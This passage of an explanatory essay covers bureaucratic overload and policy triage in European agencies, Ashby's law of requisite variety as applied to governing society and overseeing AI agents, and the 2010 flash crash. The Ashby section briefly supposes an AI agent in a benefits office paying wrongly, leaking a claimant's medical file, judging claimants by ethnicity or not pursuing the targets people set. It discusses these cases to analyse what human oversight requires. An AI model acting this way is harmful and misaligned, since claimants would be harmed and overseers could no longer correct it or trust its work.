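Unstable governments have even stronger reasons to legislate. In *Italy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) blame the country's short-lived coalitions for encouraging politicians to produce too many policies. Lack of money does not stop governments from legislating either. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023) studied 21 wealthy democracies and found that governments with more debt had larger gaps between their policies and their administrative capacity. They conclude that indebted governments keep adopting policies and save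 money on administration instead.

These incentives would add to officials' duties even if society's problems never became any harder.

### Counting policies

*Triage Bureaucracy* covers Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom (mainly England). In the book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2025), Knill, Steinebach and Zink report that between 1976 and 2020 the average number of environmental policies in these countries grew by 662%, and the number of social policies by 28.3%. Administrative resources in both fields stagnated or, in many cases, fell. The difference between the policies an administration must carry out and the staff and money it has for them is called the burden-capacity gap.

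Environmental policies increased by about 4.7% a year, which is faster than rich economies usually grow, while social policies increased by less than 0.6% a year. A government could have expanded its social administration at that lower rate without spending a larger share of national income on it. If the number of policies is a fair measure of the work of administering them, the gap in social policy was largely a choice.

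The researchers count each combination of a target and an instrument as one policy, as Zink, Knill and Steinebach explain in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, an earlier article on five of the six countries. A ban on nitrogen oxide emissions is one policy, and a tax on the same emissions is another. For environmental policy, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues list 50 targets, such as ozone or endangered plants, and 13 types of instrument, including a residual category, which makes 650 possible policies. Portugal had 2% of these in 1976 and 33% in 2018, or roughly 13 policies and 215. Environmental policy barely existed in 1976, so almost any later increase would look enormous in percentage terms.

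The count leaves out a great deal of work. A government that tightens an emission limit or adds an exemption to a benefit has not created a new policy by this definition. *The United Kingdom* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) describes how the British government began to require weekly meetings with unemployed people, which gave caseworkers far more to do but did not add to the total. Neither did the tasks that British agencies took over from the European Union after Brexit, such as running an emissions trading scheme. Denmark had the same number of social policies in 2020 as in 1977, yet staff at its municipal job centres say their work became steadily more complicated. At one point they had to sort unemployed people into up to 14 groups, each with its own registration process.

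The count of policies can also overstate the work of implementing them, because it weights every policy equally. An agency that already issues permits for nine pollutants probably needs less effort to add a tenth than it did to set up the first.

### How overloaded agencies choose what to neglect

An agency with more duties than it can perform has to delay or neglect some of them. Knill and his co-authors call this policy triage, after the sorting of patients by urgency. They judge its severity by how often an agency makes such choices and how much it gives up. Postponing a website update once a year is light triage, while routinely leaving a whole class of factories uninspected is severe.

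The book's *Appendix A Overview of the Empirical Evidence* lists ratings for 38 agencies or groups of agencies. The table adds them up by country.

| Country | Low triage | Medium triage | High triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Ireland | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Italy | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 12 |

Severe triage is more common in environmental policy, where 9 of the 22 bodies have a high rating, than in social policy, where 3 of 16 do. People are much less likely to notice a missed river inspection than a missed child benefit payment.

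The ratings rest on 157 interviews averaging about 50 minutes. Only 12 took place in the United Kingdom, including three at the Environment Agency and one at the Pensions Regulator. About 600 other people did not reply to the invitation. The researchers told potential interviewees the subject was "policy implementation" and did not mention workload, so that overworked officials would not be especially likely to volunteer. Even so, three people are a small sample of a national agency, and the ratings are more convincing where other records support them.

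### An agency that copes and one that does not

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency audits large polluters, licenses industrial and agricultural products, and guides local authorities on water, nature and air. This work has become much harder, and one official quoted in *Denmark* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2026) says "the complexity has just gone through the roof". Renewing an approval, which happens every five to ten years and is supposed to be a minor task, can now take as much work as the original evaluation. Yet the agency neglects very little. When it is short of time, it postpones tasks such as commenting on policy developments abroad.

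The main reason is that when the Danish government gives a national environmental agency a new task, it usually provides more money as well. Managers in these agencies regularly ask staff whether they are overloaded and pass the answers on to the ministries. Ministers are personally accountable for what the agencies do, and several have resigned in recent years after taking the blame for neglected duties. This gives ministers good reason to pay for inspectors. Ireland's environmental agency also has a low rating, which the researchers attribute partly to a staff culture of looking for better ways to do the work.

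England's Environment Agency has much the same purpose, though it is also responsible for flood defences. It began work in 1996 as a merger of 85 bodies and had a difficult start, but by the early 2000s it was coping well. European laws on waste water and river quality gave it many new duties, and the government funded them. After 2010 the government cut public spending while the agency's duties continued to grow.

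The results do not depend on the three interviews. The agency made 4,539 inspections of holders of licences to take water from rivers and the ground in 2018, and 2,303 in 2023. It used to assess the health of each water body every year and now does so every six years. Figures released in 2020 implied that it would inspect the average English farm once every 263 years. It also started an "incident triage project", under which staff ignored reports of minor pollution to concentrate on serious cases. Officers objected that they often could not tell how serious an incident was without going to look.

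When the agency cut back on monitoring, it also lost information about what it was neglecting. An official there said that staff could no longer spot trends before they became problems. Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt because he learned too late what his machines were doing, and a regulator that seldom inspects rivers has a similar problem, even with no machine involved.

The number of policies does not explain the difference between the two agencies. The United Kingdom has the fewest environmental policies of the six countries, and the number grew much more slowly after 2008. Budget cuts clearly contributed to the agency's trouble, but Zink and his co-authors could not separate the effect of cuts from that of new duties, because every agency in their sample that lost money had also gained work. They nevertheless called policy growth a necessary and sufficient condition for triage in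 that sample. This is hard to reconcile with the later book, in which the Danish agency gained many duties and neglects very little, while Britain's Department for Work and Pensions neglects a lot although the number of social policies hardly grew.

Better evidence that extra duties cause triage comes from the United States. *Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025) examines the Acid Rain Program, which the federal government phased in gradually, adding more work for some regional offices of the Environmental Protection Agency than for others. By comparing the offices, the researchers could look for the effect of the added work itself, which interviews in a single overworked agency cannot isolate.

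Results also vary within each country. In England, local authorities and the Pensions Regulator have low ratings. The regulator has a narrow task and some income of its own. In Denmark, the environmental offices of the 98 municipalities do most of the work on the ground and are much worse off than the national agency. A 2007 reform gave them more duties without dedicated funding, so they compete with schools and other local services for money. One office is supposed to inspect almost 500 kilometres of watercourses on foot twice a year, but it covers only about five kilometres once a year. The national agency may therefore owe some of its success to the municipalities, which took on work that the two levels used to share.

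### When lawmakers bear the cost of their laws

The example of Denmark's national agencies suggests that a government can limit how far it falls behind its own rules by making those who write policies responsible for carrying them out. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues tested this idea using data on environmental and social policy in 21 countries from 1976 to 2018.

The researchers scored each country on six features of its administration, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Three concern the burdens on policymakers: whether they are accountable for how a policy is carried out, whether they pay for it, and whether they have to organise the work. The other three concern the information policymakers get from lower levels of the administration. A country scores higher if the agencies that carry out policies can agree on a common position, if ministries consult them, and if someone evaluates policies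 before and after they take effect. They call the total "vertical policy-process integration".

To measure the gap, they compared each country's score for administrative capacity with the share of the policy grid it had filled. The score combined measures such as impartial administration, recruitment on merit, tax revenue and the ability to collect statistics, plus one measure specific to each policy field. They scaled both the score and the share so that zero was the sample average. In environmental policy, average gaps ranged from −1.65 in Norway to 1.97 in Italy, and in social policy from −1.86 in Denmark to 2.30 in Italy. A wider gap generally made environmental policies less effective, and at a gap of around 1, new ones achieved very little.

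With other factors held at their averages, moving from the lowest to the highest level of integration reduced the expected gap in social policy from 1.6 to 0.10, almost one and a half standard deviations. In environmental policy, it reduced the gap from 0.10 to −0.40, almost half a standard deviation. The environmental effect is small compared with the difference of 3.62 between Italy and Norway, so most of that difference must have other causes. In social policy, integration was associated with both fewer policies and more capacity. In environmental policy, it was mainly associated with more capacity, perhaps because international agreements leave governments less freedom to limit the number of rules.

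Within integration, listening to the agencies that carry out policies tended to have a larger effect than making policymakers bear the costs. It is also easier to introduce, because a government can start consulting its agencies without a fight over who pays. Countries with good administrations might both consult their agencies and fund them properly, which would make consultation look more effective than it is. But the effect remained when the researchers added a separate measure of general state capacity, and the accounts of 36 officials they interviewed in Denmark and Italy matched the scores. Still, the capacity measure reflects the general quality of an administration more than the number of inspectors it employs, so it may miss a case like England's agency, which lost staff in a country with a professional civil service.

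### What the gap means for the argument

Governments often fall behind their own rules, so the second premise is true of many agencies, but not all. Knill and his co-authors conclude that the mismatch between policies and resources is "neither uniform nor inevitable". Denmark's national agencies are a counterexample to any claim that human institutions must fall behind however people organise them.

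The evidence also points to a shortage of staff, whereas Kaczynski expected decisions to become too complex for people to make intelligently. English inspectors know how to inspect a farm, but the agency has too few of them. Complexity adds to their difficulties. An official at the agency complained that policies now overlap so much that nobody can remove one without disturbing others. But the Danish officials also faced growing complexity, and they coped when they had the staff. A government can even create a gap on purpose. Knill and colleagues cite the second Trump administration, which cut the staff of the American foreign aid agency by more than 90%.

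A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. If politicians gain little from paying for staff, they may keep agencies understaffed even though they could fund more people. An understaffed agency has an obvious reason to welcome software that can do some of the work for less money. Governments might then hand work over to AI because they are unwilling to pay for people, even if no problem has become too hard for people to solve.

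Someone who believes that human institutions must fall behind could reply that well-run states are only falling behind more slowly. The Environment Agency coped for about a decade before it began to fail, so an agency that copes today may not do so in 2040. Danish municipal officials say their burdens increase every year, and some fear serious trouble within five years. Norway's score of −1.65 does not prove that it has enough staff, because zero on that scale is the sample's average, not the point at which capacity matches duties.

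Keeping pace could also become too expensive. If the cost of environmental administration rose by 4.7% a year, in line with the number of policies, while the economy grew by 2%, the administration's share of the economy would double about every 27 years. Denmark could afford that for a long time, but not forever. This would fit the pattern Tainter described, in which a society's growing complexity eventually becomes too expensive to sustain.

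The calculation assumes that each new policy takes as much work to run as the last, which may be far from true. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues tested several assumptions about how quickly officials learn. If an agency applies one instrument, such as a permit, to ten different targets, the work is 10 units without any learning. It is 5.5 units if every permit after the first takes half the effort of the first, and only about 2 if each takes half the effort of the one before. Integration narrowed the gap under every assumption, but they did not measure which assumption is most accurate. Growth may also slow as environmental policy matures, as it seems to have done in the older field of social policy.

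Settling the matter would take records from the same agencies over several decades. The researchers spoke to each official only once, between 2021 and 2023, so they had to rely on people's memories to follow an agency's performance over time. A better record would give the hours of work that an agency's legal duties require, the hours its staff have, the share of duties they complete on time, and the total cost. It would also have to count cases as well as policies, since people can now use AI to write applications and complaints. If the Danish agency completed as large a share of its duties in 2040 as in 2020, while costing a stable share of national income, it would be keeping up. If it managed this only by taking a larger share of national income each year, the reply would be at least partly right. If it completed a smaller share of its duties despite the extra money, the reply would be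 much stronger.

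## How much a controller must be able to do

Records like these would show whether particular agencies were keeping up. A more ambitious argument, which doesn't depend on such records, is that mathematics rules out human control of a sufficiently complex system. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a way to manage companies' AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction). It argues that the agents' possible behaviours multiply while human capacity stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". If the same were true of government, hiring more inspectors would only postpone the failure.

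The mathematics comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics. His law of requisite variety limits what a controller with few responses can achieve.

### Ashby's law

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes control as a game between two players. One picks a disturbance. The other, the controller, sees it and picks a response, and a fixed table determines the outcome. The controller tries to get the same outcome every time. Variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, or the number of distinct responses a controller can make.

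Suppose disturbances can set a gauge to any whole number from 0 to 63, all equally likely. The controller sees the number and can lower it by up to 7. It can turn 13 into 8 and 47 into 40, but it can't bring both to the same reading. The best it can do is lower each number to the nearest multiple of eight, which leaves eight possible readings: 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56.

No other strategy would leave fewer. Under any one response, different disturbances give different readings, so each response can bring at most one disturbance to a given reading. Eight responses can bring at most eight disturbances there, and 64 disturbances must therefore leave at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 readings. In general,

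number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Counting in bits is often easier. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one of 64 disturbances takes six such questions, because 2⁶ = 64, and identifying one of eight responses takes three. Dividing the counts means subtracting the bits, so at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of variety remain in the outcome, which again means eight readings.

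The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Often, though, some disturbances have little effect. Thick walls, for example, keep a room at much the same temperature on a cold night as on a mild one. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short online statement of the law, calls this buffering and subtracts a further term for it.

Eight readings is also the best case, because the controller sees every disturbance exactly and responds consistently. Ashby gave a second version of the law that allows for inconsistency. It uses entropy (H), the average number of bits needed to identify what happened:

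H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) + H(response, given the disturbance) − H(response).

If the controller always responds the same way to a given disturbance, the middle term on the right is zero and the minimum is 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 bits. If it picks one of its eight responses at random, the middle term is 3, and all 6 bits of uncertainty remain.

Averages can hide a controller's lack of variety. Suppose one disturbance occurred 99% of the time and the other 63 shared the remaining 1%. The entropy of the disturbances would be only about 0.14 bits, and a controller with a single response would look nearly perfect in most years. But it would have no response to the rare disturbances, which might be floods or bank runs. *The CASE Framework* sensibly requires oversight to match the peak variety it will face rather than the average.

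### Three ways to cope

The obvious remedy is to give the controller more responses. If it could lower the gauge's reading by anything from 0 to 63, it could bring every reading to zero, and 6 − 6 = 0 bits would remain. For a government, more responses might mean more specialised staff, wider legal powers or better software.

Another remedy is to group disturbances that need the same response. If any reading below 8 is acceptable, the 64 disturbances fall into eight classes, and a controller that can lower the gauge by 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 can always reach an acceptable reading. Having enough responses is necessary for control but not sufficient. The original controller also had eight responses, but it could lower the gauge by at most 7, so it could never bring a reading of 40 below 8.

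A benefits office groups cases when it pays everyone in an income band the same amount. This works only if the differences the office ignores don't matter. Ashby distinguished finding a pattern that allows such grouping from lowering one's standards, which he called a "somewhat trivial solution". The Environment Agency's triage of pollution reports in England was closer to lowering standards.

The controller can also divide the problem. Suppose the 64 disturbances are combinations of two independent problems, each with eight possible states. A separate local controller with eight responses can handle each problem. Together, the two controllers can produce 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of responses, so they satisfy the law, although neither needs more than eight responses.

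Dividing a large problem into parts can save an enormous amount of work. Ashby imagined a machine with 50 inputs, each of which could take 25 values. There are about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to try. But if each input affects a separate part of the machine, someone can set the inputs one at a time, in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. Ashby thought that most of the world is divisible in this way. If it weren't, he thought, turning a page might change the lights and make the table move, and life would be impossible.

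Dividing control among local controllers fails to the extent that the parts they control affect one another. If lowering one gauge raised the other, they would have to coordinate, and the more connections there were between the parts, the more information the controllers would need to share. So how much the parts of a society depend on one another matters more for control than the society's size.

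### Why one person cannot coordinate everything

One of Ashby's exercises shows how little a person at the top can handle alone. A general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing all their possible manoeuvres would take 10 million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, so together they can report 576,000 bits, less than 6% of the total. The general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. For his army to respond to everything the enemy does, officers on the spot must make most of the decisions.

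Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators. He put Hitler's control over Germany at "just 1 man-power, and no more", but added that the claim still had to be tested. The figure measures how many separate things one man could keep under control, not how much harm he could do, since one simple order can affect millions of people if they obey it.

The complexity profile, which Yaneer Bar-Yam defined in *Complexity Rising*, can capture this difference. It is the amount of information needed to describe a system at each scale, or level of detail. The more parts act together in a behaviour, the larger its scale.

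Suppose eight people each choose between two actions, so that each choice carries one bit. A description at scale 1 covers everything they do. At scale 2, it covers only what at least two of them do together, and so on up to scale 8.

| How the eight people act | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Each scale from 3 to 8 | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8 bits | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| In four pairs | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 8 |
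| All together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 8 |

A group can do more on a large scale only if its members give up some of their individual variety. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, built this trade-off into a multi-scale version of Ashby's law. To be effective, a system needs at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale, counting only environmental conditions that require different responses. For example, two people who can't cooperate can't move a couch, even though they may be able to move many small objects in many different ways.

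The same test applies to governments. If towns have different educational needs, a single national policy has too little variety at the local scale. But if every city set its own trade policy, the country would have too little variety at the national scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their test can show that a system will fail but not that it will succeed, since a system with enough responses may still use the wrong ones.

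Bar-Yam used the complexity profile to argue that hierarchies limit how complex an organisation's collective behaviour can be. In an idealised hierarchy, two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share. Coordination between divisions must therefore pass through the person at the top, so the coordinated behaviour of the whole organisation can be no more complex than that person. Individual employees can still do varied and difficult work, because the limit applies only at the scale of the organisation. A Roman commander could make thousands of men march in one direction, which gave his decision a larger effect without making it more complex.

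Extra layers of managers help for a while, because each layer condenses what it passes upwards, but eventually even the condensed version is too much for one person. Bar-Yam expected hierarchies to give way at that point to networks, in which people coordinate directly with one another. He gave the example of a city's food supply, which thousands of shops, restaurants and suppliers keep going with nobody in charge of the whole. A brain can likewise do far more than any of its neurons because they form a network.

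Bar-Yam's argument is sound for an idealised hierarchy, but few governments resemble one. Officials in different ministries talk to each other without going through the prime minister, and Bar-Yam acknowledged that real organisations have such contacts. His claim that modern societies have become too complex for one person to control is harder to assess. He cited the fall of centrally planned economies and the reduction of middle management in companies, but these may have had other causes, such as poor incentives or cost-cutting. He did not measure what society demands of a leader. His only figure for a leader's capacity is an upper limit on what one person can communicate to another, which he put at the data in a film of a whole lifetime, or about a million CD-ROMs.

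Bar-Yam considered putting a computer in charge of allocating a country's oil, but doubted that a program could do it, because the calculation was too hard and getting the data in and out would often be impossible. Computers can now do much larger calculations, so the doubt about data is the stronger one today. An AI at the top of a hierarchy might be able to coordinate far more than one person could, but all coordination would still pass through a single point. A network of people avoids that bottleneck, so Bar-Yam's argument supports decentralisation at least as well as it supports AI.

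### Whether a controller needs a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much narrower result than its title suggests. The title seems to support the idea that a government needs a detailed model of its society and that only a machine could hold one.

They defined the best regulators as those that leave the least entropy in the outcome. They then proved that the simplest of these always responds in the same way to a given state of the system, so its behaviour could be written as a list with one response for each state. By this standard, someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains has a model of the weather. If one response is best in every state, the simplest regulator always makes it, and its "model" contains no information about the system.

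Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author has seen in mathematics. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version in which an observer can interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but those beliefs may be trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't require a government to have a detailed model of its society.

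### What the law implies about AI

Ashby saw machines as a way to overcome human limits. He imagined twenty men who had to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They couldn't adjust every room by hand, but they might succeed by maintaining air conditioners that controlled the rooms automatically. Each machine would sense the conditions in its own room, so the men wouldn't have to handle that information. At the end of the book, Ashby asked whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

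His law allows for such a machine but does not show that society needs one. That would require showing that a government couldn't cope by adding people, grouping cases or dividing the work. The law sets no fixed limit on an organisation's capacity, since a hundred officials can have far more responses between them than one. Coordinating them takes effort, as Tainter noted, but the amount depends on how closely their tasks are connected.

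The same arithmetic applies to an AI. Ashby pointed out that his result concerns how a table can be arranged, so no invention could overturn it. An AI with eight responses to the 64 disturbances would also leave at least eight readings. Greater intelligence may not add responses. If the law lets a river authority issue only eight kinds of order, an AI choosing among them has the same eight options as an official. It may choose better, but adding a ninth option would require a new law.

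AI has a clearer advantage in speed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a controller must respond often enough as well as strongly enough. A heating system that checks the temperature once a year will fail, however powerful it is. An AI that reads every pollution report within seconds could act on problems that an inspector would find months later. But speed wouldn't always be enough, because a controller's actions can cause new disturbances. If a tax authority used AI to close loopholes and taxpayers used AI to find new ones, both could respond in more ways, and the authority might be no better off.

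### Limits that no controller can escape

Some systems are hard to control because nobody can predict them for long. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast will last ten days, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An AI with measurements a thousand times more precise would gain only ten more days. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield names chaos as one reason complex systems are inherently difficult to predict and design. Another is self-organisation, in which patterns arise without anyone arranging them.

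Social systems are also reflexive, meaning that people react to predictions about themselves. If a government announced its AI's forecast that a bank would probably fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Keeping the forecast secret would help only until the government acted on it, because depositors would notice the action. A better forecaster would have to predict these reactions too, including those of people who have their own forecasting systems.

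*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists chaos among the problems facing AI systems that govern societies. It also lists the mathematical results of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, which seem less important here. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop. His proof doesn't prevent anyone from answering most of the particular questions a government faces.

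A controller can often manage without predictions by correcting errors as they appear, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Ashby showed that this kind of control can never be perfect, because the controller detects a disturbance only through the error it causes. But small errors can give enough warning to prevent large ones. This works well for room temperature and perhaps for interest rates, but badly when the first error is a disaster, such as a nuclear accident.

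These limits apply to people as much as to AI, so an AI could still govern better than people do. It might well forecast a little further ahead or correct errors sooner. But the limits make complete control of a whole society unlikely, however intelligent the controller is.

### What an overseer needs

Ashby assumed throughout that someone had already chosen the goal, so his law does not determine which outcomes anyone must control. In the gauge example, someone had to decide that a reading of 7 was as good as 0. A minister who wants equal exam results in every town needs a different response to almost every local difference, whereas one who wants every child to be able to read by age ten can ignore many of them. Pournaras and colleagues note that governments have no established science for deciding what to optimise. How much variety a government needs is therefore partly a political choice,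 and nobody can calculate it from society's complexity alone.

This greatly weakens the claim in *The CASE Framework*. Suppose an AI agent in a benefits office uses one of ten tools at each of six steps. It can follow a million sequences (about 20 bits), and no overseer could have a separate response to each. But if the overseer cares about only four outcomes, telling them apart takes two bits: the agent pays the right amount, pays too much, pays too little or leaks a claimant's medical file. *The CASE Framework* itself counts only behaviour that requires regulation, and it proposes tools that filter what overseers see and extend what they can do. Its mathematics shows that oversight fails when people must respond to more differences than they can handle, but not that overseeing AI agents always requires this.

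Ashby described a similar arrangement, in which one party sets a target and a regulator pursues it. If the regulator is perfect, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. A more capable machine could therefore give people more control, if it pursued the targets they set. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* compares this kind of control to a shepherd moving a flock without directing every sheep.

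An overseer who can't assume that the machine will follow its target must be able to notice when it doesn't and respond effectively. In the benefits office, that means recognising an underpayment and correcting it. Switching the software off is hardly an effective response if no staff could take over its work.

Sometimes people also care about the steps the software takes. If the law forbids the office to judge claimants by their ethnicity, the overseer must be able to find out whether the software did so, even when it paid the right amount. The overseer must also be able to detect a step that causes harm only years later, because by then it may be too late to correct. The overseer can leave the other steps to the software, but must still be able to tell a correct payment from a wrong one, which may require reading the medical file.

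## Algorithmic trading and what regulators could not see

In May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about twenty minutes, and financial regulators took almost five months to explain why. They had nothing like the claimant's file that a caseworker can open to check a doubtful benefits payment. By 2010 computers made most of the routine decisions in share trading, and the markets had become too fast and too fragmented for regulators to follow.

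### How computers took over trading

For most of the twentieth century, people traded shares face to face on exchange floors or by telephone. Firms then began to use trading algorithms, programs that decide when, where and at what price to buy or sell, within limits their owners set. A pension fund might use one to split a large order into thousands of small ones, because if other traders saw the whole order, they would move the price against the fund.

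*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) described how American law encouraged the change. Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, at the time. In 1975 Congress called for a national system of competing exchanges linked by technology. For years afterwards, a broker still had to send an order to a trading floor that advertised the best price, even if the floor took 10 to 20 seconds to reply. In 2005 the SEC limited this rule to prices that a computer could accept immediately, so every exchange built an electronic system. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the trading in its own listed shares in 2005 but only 25.1% in 2009, as trading moved to rival exchanges and private trading systems.

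High-frequency traders did well in this market. They use very fast computers to buy and sell for their own profit, often hold a position only briefly, and try to end each day with almost no holdings. By 2010 one firm could make more than a million trades a day, and by many estimates such firms accounted for at least half of all share trading. They competed on speed, and Schapiro pointed out that every safety check in a firm's code slows its trading.

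Congress and the SEC chose competition and electronic access, but neither decided to hand trading to algorithms. Firms automated one by one because slower firms lost money. In January 2010 the SEC asked the public whether its rules had kept pace with changes in trading, but according to the SEC Historical Society, the request drew much less discussion than the agency had hoped. The comment period closed on 21 April, fifteen days before the flash crash.

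### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in Chicago, in a futures contract called the E-mini. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, while the SEC regulates shares. When the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares in the index, traders buy the contract and sell the shares, which quickly spreads a fall from the futures market to the stock market.

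Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. The algorithm was programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

The 9% rule sounds cautious, but it let the algorithm sell faster when trading was heavier. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's confidential trading records and found that about 2.4 million contracts changed hands on an average day earlier that week. That is an average of about 5,900 a minute over the 405-minute trading day they studied. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May, it finished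 in about 20 minutes because trading was much heavier.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the contracts. They had little room for more, since the 16 accounts that Kirilenko and his colleagues put in this category never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. After about nine minutes they began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here the same contracts were passing back and forth. The algorithm still responded to the volume by selling faster.

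| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, is 1.5% below the previous day's close |
| 2:32 | The algorithm begins to sell E-mini contracts |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders begin to sell the contracts they have bought |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy the E-mini have fallen below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's computers pause trading in it for five seconds |
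| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its lowest point, down 9.2% |
| 3:00 | The Dow is down 4.3% |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes down 3.2% |

The Dow fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, losing 573 of those points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Some shares fell much further than the index. As prices plunged, many firms that normally offered to buy shares withdrew, in some cases because their software had reached its safety limits. Some had left "stub quotes", such as offers to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Customers' automatic orders to sell at any price then matched these offers. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

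The stock market already had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. The limit was normally a 10% fall in the Dow, slightly more than occurred, and at that hour, after 2:30 p.m., it was 20%. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in falling shares under its own rules, but other exchanges carried on at full speed. Some observers thought this made matters worse by sending orders to places with fewer buyers.

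### The dispute over causes

Five days later, Schapiro told Congress that the SEC could not name a single cause. Its staff had found no evidence of hackers or of a trader who typed "billion" instead of "million". On the same day, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (2010) that "We don't know" was an unacceptable answer. But the investigators had a huge task because exchanges had processed 10.3 billion shares in New York-listed companies on 6 May, compared with just over 600 million on the key day of the 1987 crash, and no single record followed an order from one exchange to another.

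The two agencies' staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and final conclusions on 30 September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains both. The staffs attributed the crash to the large automated sale, made when traders were already anxious, and to how other traders' algorithms reacted to it.

Kirilenko and his colleagues compared each second's change in high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in the price, on the day of the crash and on the three days before. The relationship hardly changed while prices were falling. These traders had never been willing to hold much, and the sale was too large for them. They made matters worse late in the decline, when they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause in trading. This research supports the official account but isn't independent of it, because the agencies' staffs had drawn on an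 early version and all its authors had worked for the CFTC.

In April 2015 the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders (CFTC, 2015). According to the CFTC, his modified software displayed four to six very large sell orders and kept them a few steps away from the current price so that nobody would accept them. It said the software had run for more than two hours before the crash, putting almost $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini. The CFTC alleged that this had contributed to the conditions for the crash, and that he had used the software on more than 400 trading days since April 2010. In 2010 an industry analyst had said there was no market manipulation, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

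Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that Sarao was to blame. Unlike Kirilenko's team, they could study unfilled orders, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders far from the current price had piled up in the hour before the crash, but on the days they tested, such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the anxious market and Waddell & Reed's sale were enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao could not have foreseen it even if his orders had helped set it off.

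When Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, he admitted that his false orders had moved E-mini prices thousands of times and earned him at least $12.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. His plea shows that spoofing worked, but not that it caused the 2010 flash crash. He helped prosecutors with other cases, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

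The large sale remains the best-supported explanation, but researchers still disagree about important details. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders for immediate sale, but two economists found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. The official explanation is the five-second pause. Aldrich and his colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund that follows the S&P 500 were arriving later and later, and that prices recovered just after the system began to label these reports as delayed. They called this evidence preliminary. They also noted that researchers can't see the code of the algorithms that traded that day, so some explanations may be impossible to rule out.

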